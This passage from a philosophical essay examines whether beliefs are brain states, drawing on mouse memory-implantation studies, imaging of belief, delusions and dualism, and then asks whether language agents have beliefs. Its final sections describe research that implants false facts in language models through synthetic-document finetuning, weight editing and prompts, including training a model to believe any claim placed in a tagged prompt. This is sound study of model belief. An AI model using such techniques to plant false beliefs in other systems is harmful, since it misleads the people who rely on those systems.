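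Stimulating the premotor cortex also may not have created a belief. The patients already intended to move and presumably believed that they were moving, and the current may only have stopped them from noticing that they no longer were. In any case, all these beliefs were about what the patients' own bodies were doing at that moment. No patient came to believe, for example, that it would rain tomorrow or that Proust was a subtle writer. Penfield was therefore probably wrong to say that stimulation could not produce belief at all, but Egnor can still defend the narrower claim that it doesn't produce abstract thought.

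### False memories in mice

Experimenters can control which cells they activate much more precisely in mice. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used genetically altered mice whose recently active neurons could be made sensitive to light. A drug in the animals' food prevented this, so the researchers could choose when it happened by withdrawing the drug. They proceeded as follows:

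1. They withdrew the drug and let a mouse explore box A. Neurons that were active there, in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus, became sensitive to light.
2. The next day, with the mouse back on the drug, they put it in box B and gave it shocks to the feet while they used light to reactivate the cells from box A.
3. On the following two days, they put the mouse in box A or in another box, C, and measured how much it froze, as frightened mice do.

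The eight mice froze more than usual in box A, where nothing bad had happened, but not in box C. Six control mice, whose cells did not respond to light, did not show this fear of A. In another experiment, the mice had visited both A and C before the shocks. Eleven mice with reactivated cells froze in A but not in C, while 12 mice without light-sensitive cells and nine that received no light did not develop this fear. When the researchers labelled the cells from C instead, the mice came to fear C but not A.

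*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* warns that freezing doesn't prove that an animal remembers anything, since experimenters can trigger it from many parts of the brain. This objection applies mainly to freezing that occurs while the cells are being stimulated. The light was off during the main tests, so only the sight, smell and feel of box A could cause fear. Ramirez and colleagues also trained mice in the same way to fear one of two connected chambers, and the mice then avoided it. One learned state thus affected both freezing and where the animals chose to go.

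The researchers chose those cells because box A had activated them, so they did not have to decipher the cells' activity. Causal theories use roughly the same relation, between a state and its cause, to explain why the state is about one thing and not another. But the method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where different boxes activated many of the same cells. The overlap there was about 30 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. The researchers suggest that CA1 may rely more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active.

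A mouse with this false memory behaves as if box A were dangerous. The mouse would have a false belief if it represents A as a place where shocks happen, but a simple link between the box and fear could also explain its behaviour. Teaching the mouse in another box that such shocks no longer hurt could help distinguish the two explanations. The mouse should then stop fearing A straight away if it believed that shocks happen there, but continue to freeze in A if it had only the link.

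*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, describes later experiments in which switching off the labelled cells during recall weakened the animals' fear, and stimulating such cells in adult mice recovered memories from infancy that the mice had apparently forgotten. The recovery would be hard to explain if nothing of those memories had survived, so it supports Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between storing a representation and having access to it, at least for a mouse's memories of places. The experiments do not show whether a mouse still *believed* anything about a place while it could not retrieve the memory.

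### Mice that act as if they were somewhere else

Many cells in the hippocampus are *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre track in virtual reality. A mouse received sugar water if it waited for three seconds in a certain zone and licked at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, it failed the trial.

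The researchers recorded about 600 neurons per session and identified the place cells that fired in the reward zone. They then used light to activate some of these cells while the mouse was still in the middle of the track. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded, but over 12 sessions with eight mice, the animals licked more than usual at that point. Activating place cells for the start of the track did not have this effect, nor did activating a larger number of cells that were not place cells.

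We would expect this result if the mice wrongly believed they were in the reward zone, but also if those cells had simply become linked to licking. When the researchers activated the cells for the start of the track while mice were in the middle, the mice more often ran past the reward zone, as they might if they thought they had further to go. This is harder to explain by a link to licking.

The experiment was less precise than it sounds, because the light probably activated some cells outside the layer the researchers could see. The stimulation also affected later trials. The mice began to slow down before they reached the point where the light came on, as if they had learned to anticipate it, and many place cells changed the location they responded to.

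### Recording expectations

A recording can show what neural activity accompanies an expectation without anyone changing that activity. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 139 mice, collected by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. For 20 to 100 trials, the pattern had an 80 per cent chance of appearing on one side. Then the favoured side switched without warning.

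On some trials the pattern was invisible, so the mice could only guess. They were right on 58.7 per cent of these trials, which shows they had some idea which side was more likely. An ideal observer that estimated the probability from past trials and matched its guesses to it would have been right on 61.1 per cent.

The researchers tried to work out this ideal estimate from neural activity just before each pattern appeared, and succeeded in 73 of 242 brain regions, including early visual areas, areas that control movement and parts of the frontal cortex. A stricter analysis, which combined these data with images of the brain's surface, left 58 regions. The extracted estimates also predicted which way the mice would guess. Differences in posture and eye position explained only part of the signal.

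The mice seem to have made a characteristic mistake. They based their expectations on which side they had recently *chosen*, even when the choice was wrong. The rule that fitted their behaviour best resembles the one for learning about rewards, with each choice counting as 1 for right and 0 for left:

- new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (latest choice − old expectation)

With a typical learning rate of about 0.18, a mouse that starts at 0.5 and chooses right twice would move to 0.59 and then to 0.66. Neural activity reflected the same mistake, since guesses based on it were also less accurate after a wrong choice. A belief is how a creature takes the world to be, which may differ from how the world is. Activity that tracked only the patterns on the screen would not have reflected the animals' error.

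One could still describe the signal as preparation to turn the wheel, or as attention to one side, rather than as an expectation. Findling and colleagues reply that the name matters less than the fact that the signal predicts the mouse's choices and depends on its last five or six choices. That is reasonable in neuroscience, but the name matters more if the question is whether the mouse has a belief, because a readiness to turn a wheel would be only one of the dispositions that make up the belief that something will appear on the right.

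It is also uncertain how widespread such signals are in other tasks. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) had mice judge the pitch of tones when one answer earned a larger reward. They could tell from activity in the auditory cortex which tone the mouse had heard, regardless of which reward it expected, while cells in the medial prefrontal cortex combined expected reward with choice. The two results don't directly conflict, because expecting a reward is different from expecting a picture on the right.

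### Judging statements true or false

In 2008 Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow, to study belief in the human brain. They showed people statements about mathematics, geography, ethics, religion, their own lives and other subjects, and asked whether each was true, false or undecidable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, was more active when people judged a statement true than when they judged it false, because its activity fell further for statements they rejected.

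Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, point out that Harris's group did not measure how certain people were of their answers. People may be more certain of what they accept than of what they reject, so the scans might have shown certainty rather than belief. Members of Bruns's group had already repeated the experiment in 2024 with separate ratings of certainty. They found a similar effect of belief in the same area and linked uncertainty to a different area, higher in the frontal cortex.

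In the 2025 experiment, 27 people judged 120 statements such as "I am lazy", about themselves, someone close to them or Angela Merkel. Both effects appeared again, but the effect of belief was clear only while people read the statements, whereas in 2024 it had been stronger while they answered. The researchers say their sample was probably too small.

If the effect is real, it reflects an attitude towards a statement rather than the statement's content, since the same area responds whether someone accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 or that they are lazy. *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* (Harris, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) extended the work to religion. According to Bruns and colleagues, the effect was again independent of content, though religious statements also involved areas associated with emotion and the self. Nobody could therefore tell from this activity alone that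 Ana expects rain. The activity may not be specific to belief, since researchers have also linked the area to reward and to positive views of oneself. It also accompanies the judging of a statement, which takes a few seconds, whereas Ana's belief lasts all night.

### Delusions after brain injury

Brain damage can change what people believe about their own bodies and about other people. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people with a paralysed left arm insist that nothing is wrong with it, or that it belongs to somebody else. In the *Capgras delusion*, which sometimes follows a brain injury, a person believes that an impostor has replaced a spouse or other relative.

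The injury can hardly contain a belief about an impostor. A widely discussed explanation is that the patient still recognises the relative's face but no longer has the usual emotional response to it. An impostor would explain this strange experience. However, some people lose the emotional response without becoming deluded, so many psychologists suppose that a second problem stops the patient from rejecting the implausible idea. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may have a milder effect of this sort. In 2012 Erik Asp and his colleagues reported that people with such damage were more likely to believe misleading advertisements. The content of a delusion may therefore depend on experience and background knowledge and not only on the injury, much as drugs that affect dopamine did not determine whether a patient would gamble or shop.

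It is also unclear to what extent people with delusions believe what they say. A man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife may go on living with the supposed impostor and never look for his wife. Schwitzgebel would probably say that the man is in between believing and not believing it. A representationalist could say that the man has stored the belief but that it doesn't reach the systems that control most of his behaviour.

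A dualist can say that the damaged brain gives a healthy mind false information, just as a faulty fuel gauge misleads a competent driver. This explains the missing emotional response well, but the failure to reject the idea less well. If an immaterial mind does the reasoning, it should notice how unlikely the idea is. Princess Elisabeth asked Descartes why vapours in the body should impair a soul's reasoning, and her question applies here too. Followers of Aquinas can answer that the intellect normally needs imagination and sensation, which are bodily. But if more of a person's judgment depends on the brain, an intellect without a brain has less to do.

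### Correlation, dependence, realisation and identity

Evidence that beliefs depend on the brain refutes dualism only if it establishes a relation between them that dualism rules out, though it is often taken as a refutation.

| Relation | What it means in Ana's case | Which dualists can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | She has the belief when her brain is in a certain state | All of them, including Leibniz |
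| Causal dependence | Changing her brain changes what she believes | Any who think that the brain affects the mind |
| Realisation by the brain | A neural state fills the belief's causal role | Property dualists who think that having content is something more than filling the role |
| Identity | Her belief is a neural state | Some property dualists, for her particular belief, but not for the kind of belief |

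The imaging experiments and the mouse recordings provide evidence of correlation. The experiments with electrodes and light, and the effects of injury, show causal dependence. Both findings fit Descartes's view that movements in the brain cause sensations in the soul. Epiphenomenalists also expect changes in the brain to change beliefs, because they think the brain produces beliefs.

Deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, can relieve depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *Neuromodulation and the mind-brain relation*, Glannon (2015) argues that such results discredit dualism and support nonreductive materialism. He adds that mental activity can also change brain activity. In cognitive behaviour therapy, people with depression learn to think differently, and their brain activity changes. In neurofeedback, people watch a display of their own brain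 activity and learn to alter it.

These results count against dualism as Glannon defines it, the view that minds work independently of brains. But a dualist who believes that mind and brain interact would expect thoughts to alter the brain. A reductive materialist can equally explain therapy as one set of brain processes changing another. The evidence shows that thinking and neural activity either affect each other or are the same thing, and all three views allow for one or the other.

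To establish that a neural state realises a belief, researchers would have to show that it plays the belief's whole causal role. The second premise of Lewis's argument for identity is that neural states do play such roles. The mouse experiments provide part of this evidence for a simple memory. Being in box A activates certain cells, reactivating them during shocks makes the mouse fear the box, and switching off such cells during recall weakens the fear. If these cells and their connections also played the rest of the memory's causal role, there would be good reason to say that they realise it.

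A dualist could say that the cells produce an immaterial memory, which then causes the fear, and the mouse's behaviour would look the same. To rule this out, researchers would have to trace the whole path from the hippocampus to the muscles and find no gap in the physical causes. That would be direct evidence for causal closure in that case. Nobody has done this for a mouse's fear of a box, let alone for Ana's belief about rain.

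The experiment also leaves open which neural state, if any, the memory is identical to. The mouse's memory lasts while those cells are quiet, as Ana's belief lasts while she sleeps, so it can't be the burst of activity that the light switched on. A better candidate is some lasting change in the cells or in their connections. Even if researchers found this change and showed that it played the memory's whole causal role, realizer and role functionalists could accept the data and still disagree about whether the memory is that change.

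Egnor's view is easier to test than Descartes's, because Egnor assigns sensation, memory and emotion to the brain and only intellect and will to the soul. Stimulation that gave someone a new belief about mathematics, or made an invalid argument seem valid to them, would count against his view. Ross could accept such a result, since he allows that thinking may need a physical medium.

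## What each account requires of an artificial system

Neuroscientists looking for Ana's belief about rain can usually assume she has one, but people disagree about whether an artificial system has beliefs at all. Suppose Ana asks a travel assistant to plan a visit to her cousin. The assistant consists of a large language model (a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), a text file for memory, and tools for searching timetables, buying tickets and booking taxis. A simple program runs the model repeatedly, gives it the relevant parts of the file each time, and carries out the action it selects. After a search, the line "The train leaves at 9:00" appears in the file, below a line from Ana's instructions, "Goal: get Ana onto the train". The assistant then books a taxi for 8:20.

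Whether it believes that the train leaves at nine, and wants Ana to catch it, depends on what believing and wanting are.

### The conditions

| Account | What the belief requires | What the desire requires |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | A representation that the train leaves at nine, which the assistant uses as information | A representation of Ana catching the train, which it uses as a goal |
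| Common-sense functionalism | A state that timetables tend to cause and that combines with desires to cause suitable actions | A state that combines with such beliefs to cause those actions |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that works as psychologists find human beliefs work | A state that works as they find human desires work |
| Dispositionalism without experience | Stable tendencies to speak, infer and act as if the train leaves at nine | A tendency to do whatever it believes will get her on board |
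| Dispositionalism with experience | The same tendencies, and others such as feeling surprised if the train leaves at ten | On the pleasure-based theory, a tendency to feel pleased if she catches it |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes best sense if it has this belief | Behaviour that makes best sense if it also has this desire |
| Type identity | The kind of physical state that is this belief in humans, or in systems of its own kind | The same for the desire |
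| Immaterialism | A non-physical state or property with this content | The same for the desire |

Some of these conditions are easy to test. If someone changes the line in the file to "The train leaves at 10:00" and the taxi booking stays at 8:20, the line was not guiding the assistant. If the railway cancels the train and the assistant looks for a bus, it has at least some of the flexibility people expect of a desire. But no such test would satisfy someone who thinks beliefs require experience or neurons.

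The strict form of type identity rules out beliefs and desires in the assistant because it has no neurons. Lewis's version allows one kind of state for humans and another for Martians, so it could allow a third for computers. But we would then have to use a belief's causal role to identify which state of the computer it is, and that is the same test functionalists use.

Functionalists also disagree about how much a system's internal organisation matters. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, identifies cognition with how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever happens in between. He imagines a version of Block's lookup machine that replaces a person's brain and controls the body. On his view, the machine would have the person's beliefs if its outputs depended on its inputs exactly as the brain's did. Most functionalists would say it had the wrong internal organisation.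 Pelczar doesn't think anyone is yet in a position to judge that existing language models are thinking agents, but he says his arguments imply that we should at least consider the possibility.

### The argument of "AI Wellbeing"

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, on most accounts of belief and desire, *language agents* already have both. This is their term for systems like Ana's assistant. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Joon Sung Park and his colleagues built in 2023. Each character had a file of memories in English. A language model rated the memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and planned the character's day. One character, whose initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited all the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their answers in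 its plans.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The best candidate for a language agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory that means P. The best candidate for its desire that P is a sentence such as "You desire that P".
2. These sentences have content, and they cause the agent to act in ways that fit their content.
3. Representationalism and Lewis's functionalism require little more than this.
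4. Interpretationism, and dispositionalism without experience, require only the resulting pattern of behaviour.
5. So on all these accounts, language agents have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on some accounts, language agents may not have beliefs or desires. If language agents are not conscious, they are borderline believers at best under Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, and they have no desires under the pleasure-based theory. Psychofunctionalists may also exclude them, because their internal workings are so different from those of people.

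For representationalists, the second step needs more support. "The train leaves at 9:00" is true or false because of how English speakers use those words, and it would be just as true or false in Ana's paper diary. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the agents' language of thought is English. But Fodor's language of thought is the code in which thinking happens, and the model converts each line of the file into long lists of numbers before processing it. Nobody can tell from the file whether the model then treats the sentence as a structure of reusable parts, as Fodor's theory requires.

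Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that people can keep beliefs in notebooks. Their example was Otto, a man with memory loss who writes down what he needs to know. Otto understands what he reads, so even if a language model's memory file is like his notebook, we still have to ask whether the language model understands anything.

The claim about desire is weaker still. An actress whose script says "You want to marry the duke" does not want to marry him. A line about a desire can be the agent's desire only if it makes the agent pursue the goal in varied circumstances, so the evidence must come from what the agent does, such as the work on the party. Even such behaviour would not be enough on Schroeder's theory. He thinks a desire drives learning, but a typical language model's connection strengths stay fixed while it plans a trip.

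Anyone could give the assistant a new goal by editing one line, which shows that its goals are shallow but not that it has none. Drugs can quickly change what a patient with Parkinson's disease wants, and the patient's new desires are still desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also need to avoid crediting characters in novels with beliefs. They suggest that a system has no mental states if the explanation for everything it does depends on somebody else's thoughts about that behaviour, as a puppet's movements depend on what the puppeteer intends. Ana's assistant seems to pass this test, because Ana asked for a ticket but never thought about a taxi at 8:20. However, the test seems to make having beliefs depend on how closely someone else is in control. If a puppeteer completely controlled a living man's limbs, the man could still believe that it was raining.

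Agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because interpretationists and many dispositionalists rely on nearly the same facts about behaviour. If behaviour is a poor guide to belief in machines, both groups will be wrong.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that people will soon disagree about whether some machines are conscious, and that no available theory will settle the matter. They will still need to say what a machine is likely to do. For this purpose Schwitzgebel defines *belief\**, which has the behavioural side of belief, and the cognitive side so far as it can be explained through behaviour, but requires no experience. Applied to the assistant, his conditions are roughly these:

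- When someone asks when the train leaves, it consistently answers nine.
- It often mentions the time when this is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies that the train leaves at nine or says that it doesn't know.
- It draws obvious conclusions when they matter, such as that a taxi at 9:15 would be too late.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

In March 2025, several model generations ago, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. He thought such models probably had no belief\* about this, though they might have a belief\* that Paris is the capital of France. The conditions for having a belief\* are deliberately vague, and he recommends attributing one whenever doing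 so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

The idea is most useful for robots. Suppose a nurse's robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday and somebody has secretly moved them. If the robot goes to that drawer, tells others that the pills are there, and starts searching when it finds the drawer empty, it is natural to say that it thought they were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk and eventually treat the question of whether robots "really" believe things as a quibble, which would change what the word "belief" means.

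Belief\* lets people predict what the assistant will do without settling whether it is conscious. But a lookup table of the kind Block and Pelczar describe would have beliefs\* too, so the concept doesn't help anyone who thinks it matters how a machine produces its answers.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) compares three attitudes to language models. The first is that they are *mindless machines*, to which it is both false and inappropriate to attribute mental states. People often defend this by saying that a model only predicts the next word or multiplies matrices. Shevlin replies that one can describe any complex information-processing system at several levels. An engineer's account of matrix multiplication does not show that the assistant has no belief about the train, just as a physiologist's account of the nerve signals in Ana's arm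 does not show that she had no belief about rain.

Shevlin thinks mechanisms matter more for some mental states than for others. Some people who report having no mental images can still work out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say they do the task without imagery, not that they have imagery of another kind, because the word "imagery" implies a certain mechanism. Shevlin calls states like imagery *deep*, and includes pain and nausea among them. He considers belief and desire comparatively *shallow*, since people attribute them from stable patterns of behaviour. A representationalist like Fodor would disagree about belief, so the distinction doesn't settle the dispute between the accounts.

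On the second view, language models are *mere roleplayers*. Ana may say that her assistant wants her to catch the train, just as she says that Hamlet wants revenge, and this helps her predict what it will do. The view explains why models sometimes claim to have bodies or feelings. They learned from text by people who do have them, so we would expect such claims whether or not they were true. But an actor who plays Hamlet has real beliefs and intentions, which explain how he keeps the performance consistent. If nobody is playing the assistant, a defender of this view has to explain why the assistant responds to a new departure time by changing the taxi booking.

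One could answer that training on human writing is enough to produce the right patterns. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less so for recent ones that keep a stable character, use tools and cooperate with other systems. His objection shows that something must organise the behaviour, but not that beliefs and desires do so.

He is most sympathetic to the third view, that language models are *minimal cognitive agents*, which may have beliefs and desires but perhaps few other mental states. He suggests replacing the question of whether a state is a belief with questions of degree, such as how well it responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in reasoning, and how much emotion it involves. Ana's belief about rain might score highly on the first two, and her neighbour's religious faith might score highly on the third. The assistant's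 state might score fairly well on the first two but involve no emotion. A chess computer's state would score lower on the second, because it is useful only in chess.

This is a sensible way to compare systems, but Shevlin sets aside the question of whether their states have real content, and admits that his case is incomplete without an answer. A state must be about the train to be a belief that the train leaves at nine, however well it scores in other respects.

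### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no program can provide content by itself. His target was a program that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant, the program could answer that he had not eaten it.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a set of rules in English. People pass him Chinese characters, which he can tell apart only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to pass back. The people outside are asking questions in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his reasoning as follows:

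1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Given enough time, someone could also do the travel assistant's calculations by hand. They would get the numbers the assistant uses to book Ana's taxi, but would have no idea that a train was involved.

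According to the *systems reply*, the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the records, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't know which character means "hamburger". But he might contain a system without sharing its mental states. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't describe Searle's height or his breakfast. The philosopher David Cole concludes that if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind isn't Searle's, so his ignorance isn't evidence about it. This is a good objection to Searle's inference, but it isn't a reason to think that such a mind exists.

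The *robot reply* is that a computer could understand words if it controlled a robot that saw and handled the things they stand for. Searle points out that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, and that if he sat inside the robot, the signals from its camera would be more meaningless symbols to him. Fodor agreed with him about programs but not about robots. He said that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, but it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. Twin Earth supports Fodor. If what Ana's state is about depends partly on what falls from the clouds, we shouldn't expect to find its content by looking only at what happens inside her.

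Searle's argument therefore makes a good case that a program, considered only as rules for manipulating symbols, is not enough for content. Many of his opponents can accept this, since they think content also requires the right causes or history. But Ana's assistant is a running machine, not just a program, and a change in the railway's timetable can change what it does. This connection is less direct than a robot's, because all the assistant receives about trains is text produced by people or other machines, and theories of content differ on whether that is enough.

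### Borrowed content

Searle says that any content computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. A timetable is about trains because railway staff and passengers read it that way. If "9:00" in an AI assistant's memory file means nine o'clock only because people read it that way, its content comes from them, as the timetable's does.

This is convincing for the file but less so for what happens inside the model. Nobody decided what each pattern of activity in the network would stand for, and Ana never sees these patterns. If they have content, it must come from something other than a convention about how to read them, such as their causes, their effects or the training that shaped them. A theory that gives content only to products of natural selection would exclude them. A theory on which learning also creates functions might include them, but its proponents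 would have to explain whether training gave a pattern the function of tracking trains or only of predicting words about trains.

Relying on other people's words does not automatically make content borrowed. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh depends on doctors for what "arthritis" means, yet he has a real belief about the disease. Someone who agrees with Searle can answer that the man intends to use the word as his doctor does, and that this intention already has content of its own. An AI assistant would need something comparable to depend on others in the same way.

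### Materialists and dualists on both sides

A materialist can deny that any existing computer has beliefs. Searle thinks that brains are machines that think, but that mental content depends on the brain's particular causal powers, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry. A computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. He allows that Martians made of other materials might have the same powers, and says that only empirical research could settle this. Pelczar describes a stronger view, which he attributes to Block and calls *organicism*, that only biological organisms can have minds like ours.

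Searle accuses defenders of strong AI of a kind of dualism, because they think that the mind does not depend on the particular properties of the brain. The accusation is unfair to most of them, since they think a mind needs some physical basis, just as a clock can be made of brass or plastic but must be made of something. When Searle compares thinking with photosynthesis, he also assumes that thinking is more like making sugar than like keeping time.

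Dualists can accept that machines have beliefs. If a law of nature gives a belief its content whenever a brain has a certain organisation, the same law might apply to a computer with that organisation. Pelczar holds a similar view of consciousness. He thinks it is distinct from a system's inputs and outputs but tied to them by natural law. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not believe in souls, but say that if humans had them, artificial systems might have them too.

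Ross's argument about addition also does not by itself distinguish Ana from her assistant. If no physical process can be a case of adding, the assistant's physical processes do not add when it works out how long the taxi will take, but neither do Ana's neurons when she checks the result. Ross thinks people can add because they are more than physical. To deny that the assistant can add, he also needs to show that nothing immaterial accompanies its calculations.

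## Evidence for beliefs and desires in language models

Researchers who have a copy of a language model can read and change every number inside it, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain. It is harder to find out what the numbers represent and whether any of them amount to a belief or a desire.

### Reading truth from activations

The model in Ana's assistant represents a line such as "The train leaves at 9:00" as lists of numbers, which it updates in many successive layers. The numbers at a given moment are the model's *activations*.

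A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to predict something from activations. To build one that detects truth, researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false, and record the activations at the end of each. The probe learns a multiplier for each number, so that the total is high for true statements and low for false ones. A standard formula turns the total into a probability:

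- z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b
- probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The h's are the activations, and the probe learns the w's and b. Suppose there are only two activations, and the probe has learned the multipliers 1.5 and −1, with b = 0. A statement with activations 2 and 1 gives z = 2 and a probability of 0.88, and one with activations 0.5 and 2 gives z = −1.25 and a probability of 0.22.

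If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates the problem with Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and his colleagues built in 2023 and trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Their probes could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. However, a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from those moves.

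To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations so that the probe would read a square differently. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Another version, trained on games with only three of the four opening moves, did equally well on games with the fourth. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than on one consistent model of the board. Even so, it contains states that carry information about the board and guide its predictions. These states play only part of a belief's role, because the model predicts legal moves and has no apparent desire to win.

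In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a way to test whether a model's internal state can misrepresent something. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", and a probe shows that its activations mark the subject as singular. If researchers change only that marking to plural and the model now produces "are", this is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The test assumes that the state's function is to track whether the subject is singular or plural, and a theory of content would have to justify that assumption.

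### Four standards for a belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 that a state inside a language model should meet four standards before anyone calls it a belief. The table applies their standards to a state in Ana's assistant that supposedly marks sentences as true.

| Standard | What it requires | How the state could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It tends to track the truth | It marks every departure time as true, whatever the timetable says |
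| Coherence | It is logically consistent | It marks "The train leaves at nine" and "The train does not leave at nine" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works on every subject | A probe that works for capital cities fails for train times |
| Use | The model relies on it | Researchers reverse it, and the assistant still books the taxi for 8:20 |

Probes have shown this failure of coherence in experiments. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a set of statements and then tested them on their negations, where the probes did worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do this, because it would give a statement and its negation the same label. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

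This finding is a problem for the probes, but it does not show that the models have no beliefs. The standards are also too strict if a state has to meet them perfectly to count as a belief. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were inconsistent for years, and a person with separate memory stores might fail the uniformity standard. The accuracy standard has to apply to the model's beliefs as a group, since any one belief may be false.

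### Implanting false facts

Another approach is to give a model a false belief and see how far its effects spread. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in a model called Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were plausible news, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

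- *Prompting:* they tried 20 persuasive instructions for each claim and kept the one that worked best.
- *Mechanistic editing:* they altered the weights, or connection strengths, that link a subject to a particular fact.
- *Synthetic document finetuning:* they trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents that took the claim for granted, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

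One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, because both depend on how hot ovens run. Across the claims, prompted and finetuned models usually relied on the false information in such tasks, though less often when it was absurd, while edited models mostly did not rely on it.

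The methods differed more when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claims over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claims, whereas finetuned models kept all but the least plausible ones. Longer reasoning had little effect on a finetuned model. The model sometimes acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

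The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist could call this a case of in-between belief. The scoring excluded answers that did not clearly fit either the false claim or the true one, so it probably missed some such cases.

It is also unclear how strongly a belief should resist argument. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's view that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence. By that standard, a model that kept its claim about cakes whatever anyone told it would look *less* like a believer. The best evidence of belief would be if a model gave up the claim for good reasons but kept it when the objections were bad.

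Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes on ordinary facts. After finetuning, the probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. They did the same after prompting, even though prompted models gave up the claims easily. So a probe can class a claim as true even when the model's commitment to it is shallow.

In a stricter test, the researchers used finetuning to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these topics to separate truth from falsehood, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all the implanted claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier news. Even where the probes succeeded, the model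 may not have disbelieved the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording.

### Believing whatever the prompt contains

Finetuning a new model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They mostly used Qwen3-8B, a small model, which learned in training to produce documents that assumed the tag's contents were true. In one test, the tag contained the claims that New York City was the capital of Canada and was in the Himalayas, and the user asked for an itinerary for visiting Canada's capital.

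An answer counted as showing belief if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims that were not in the training data, 9 per cent of the original model's answers met this criterion. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 other claims, and to 86 per cent after 10,000. Over that range, each tenfold increase in claims added about ten percentage points, which can't continue for long. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, so the model might do worse on claims of a different kind.

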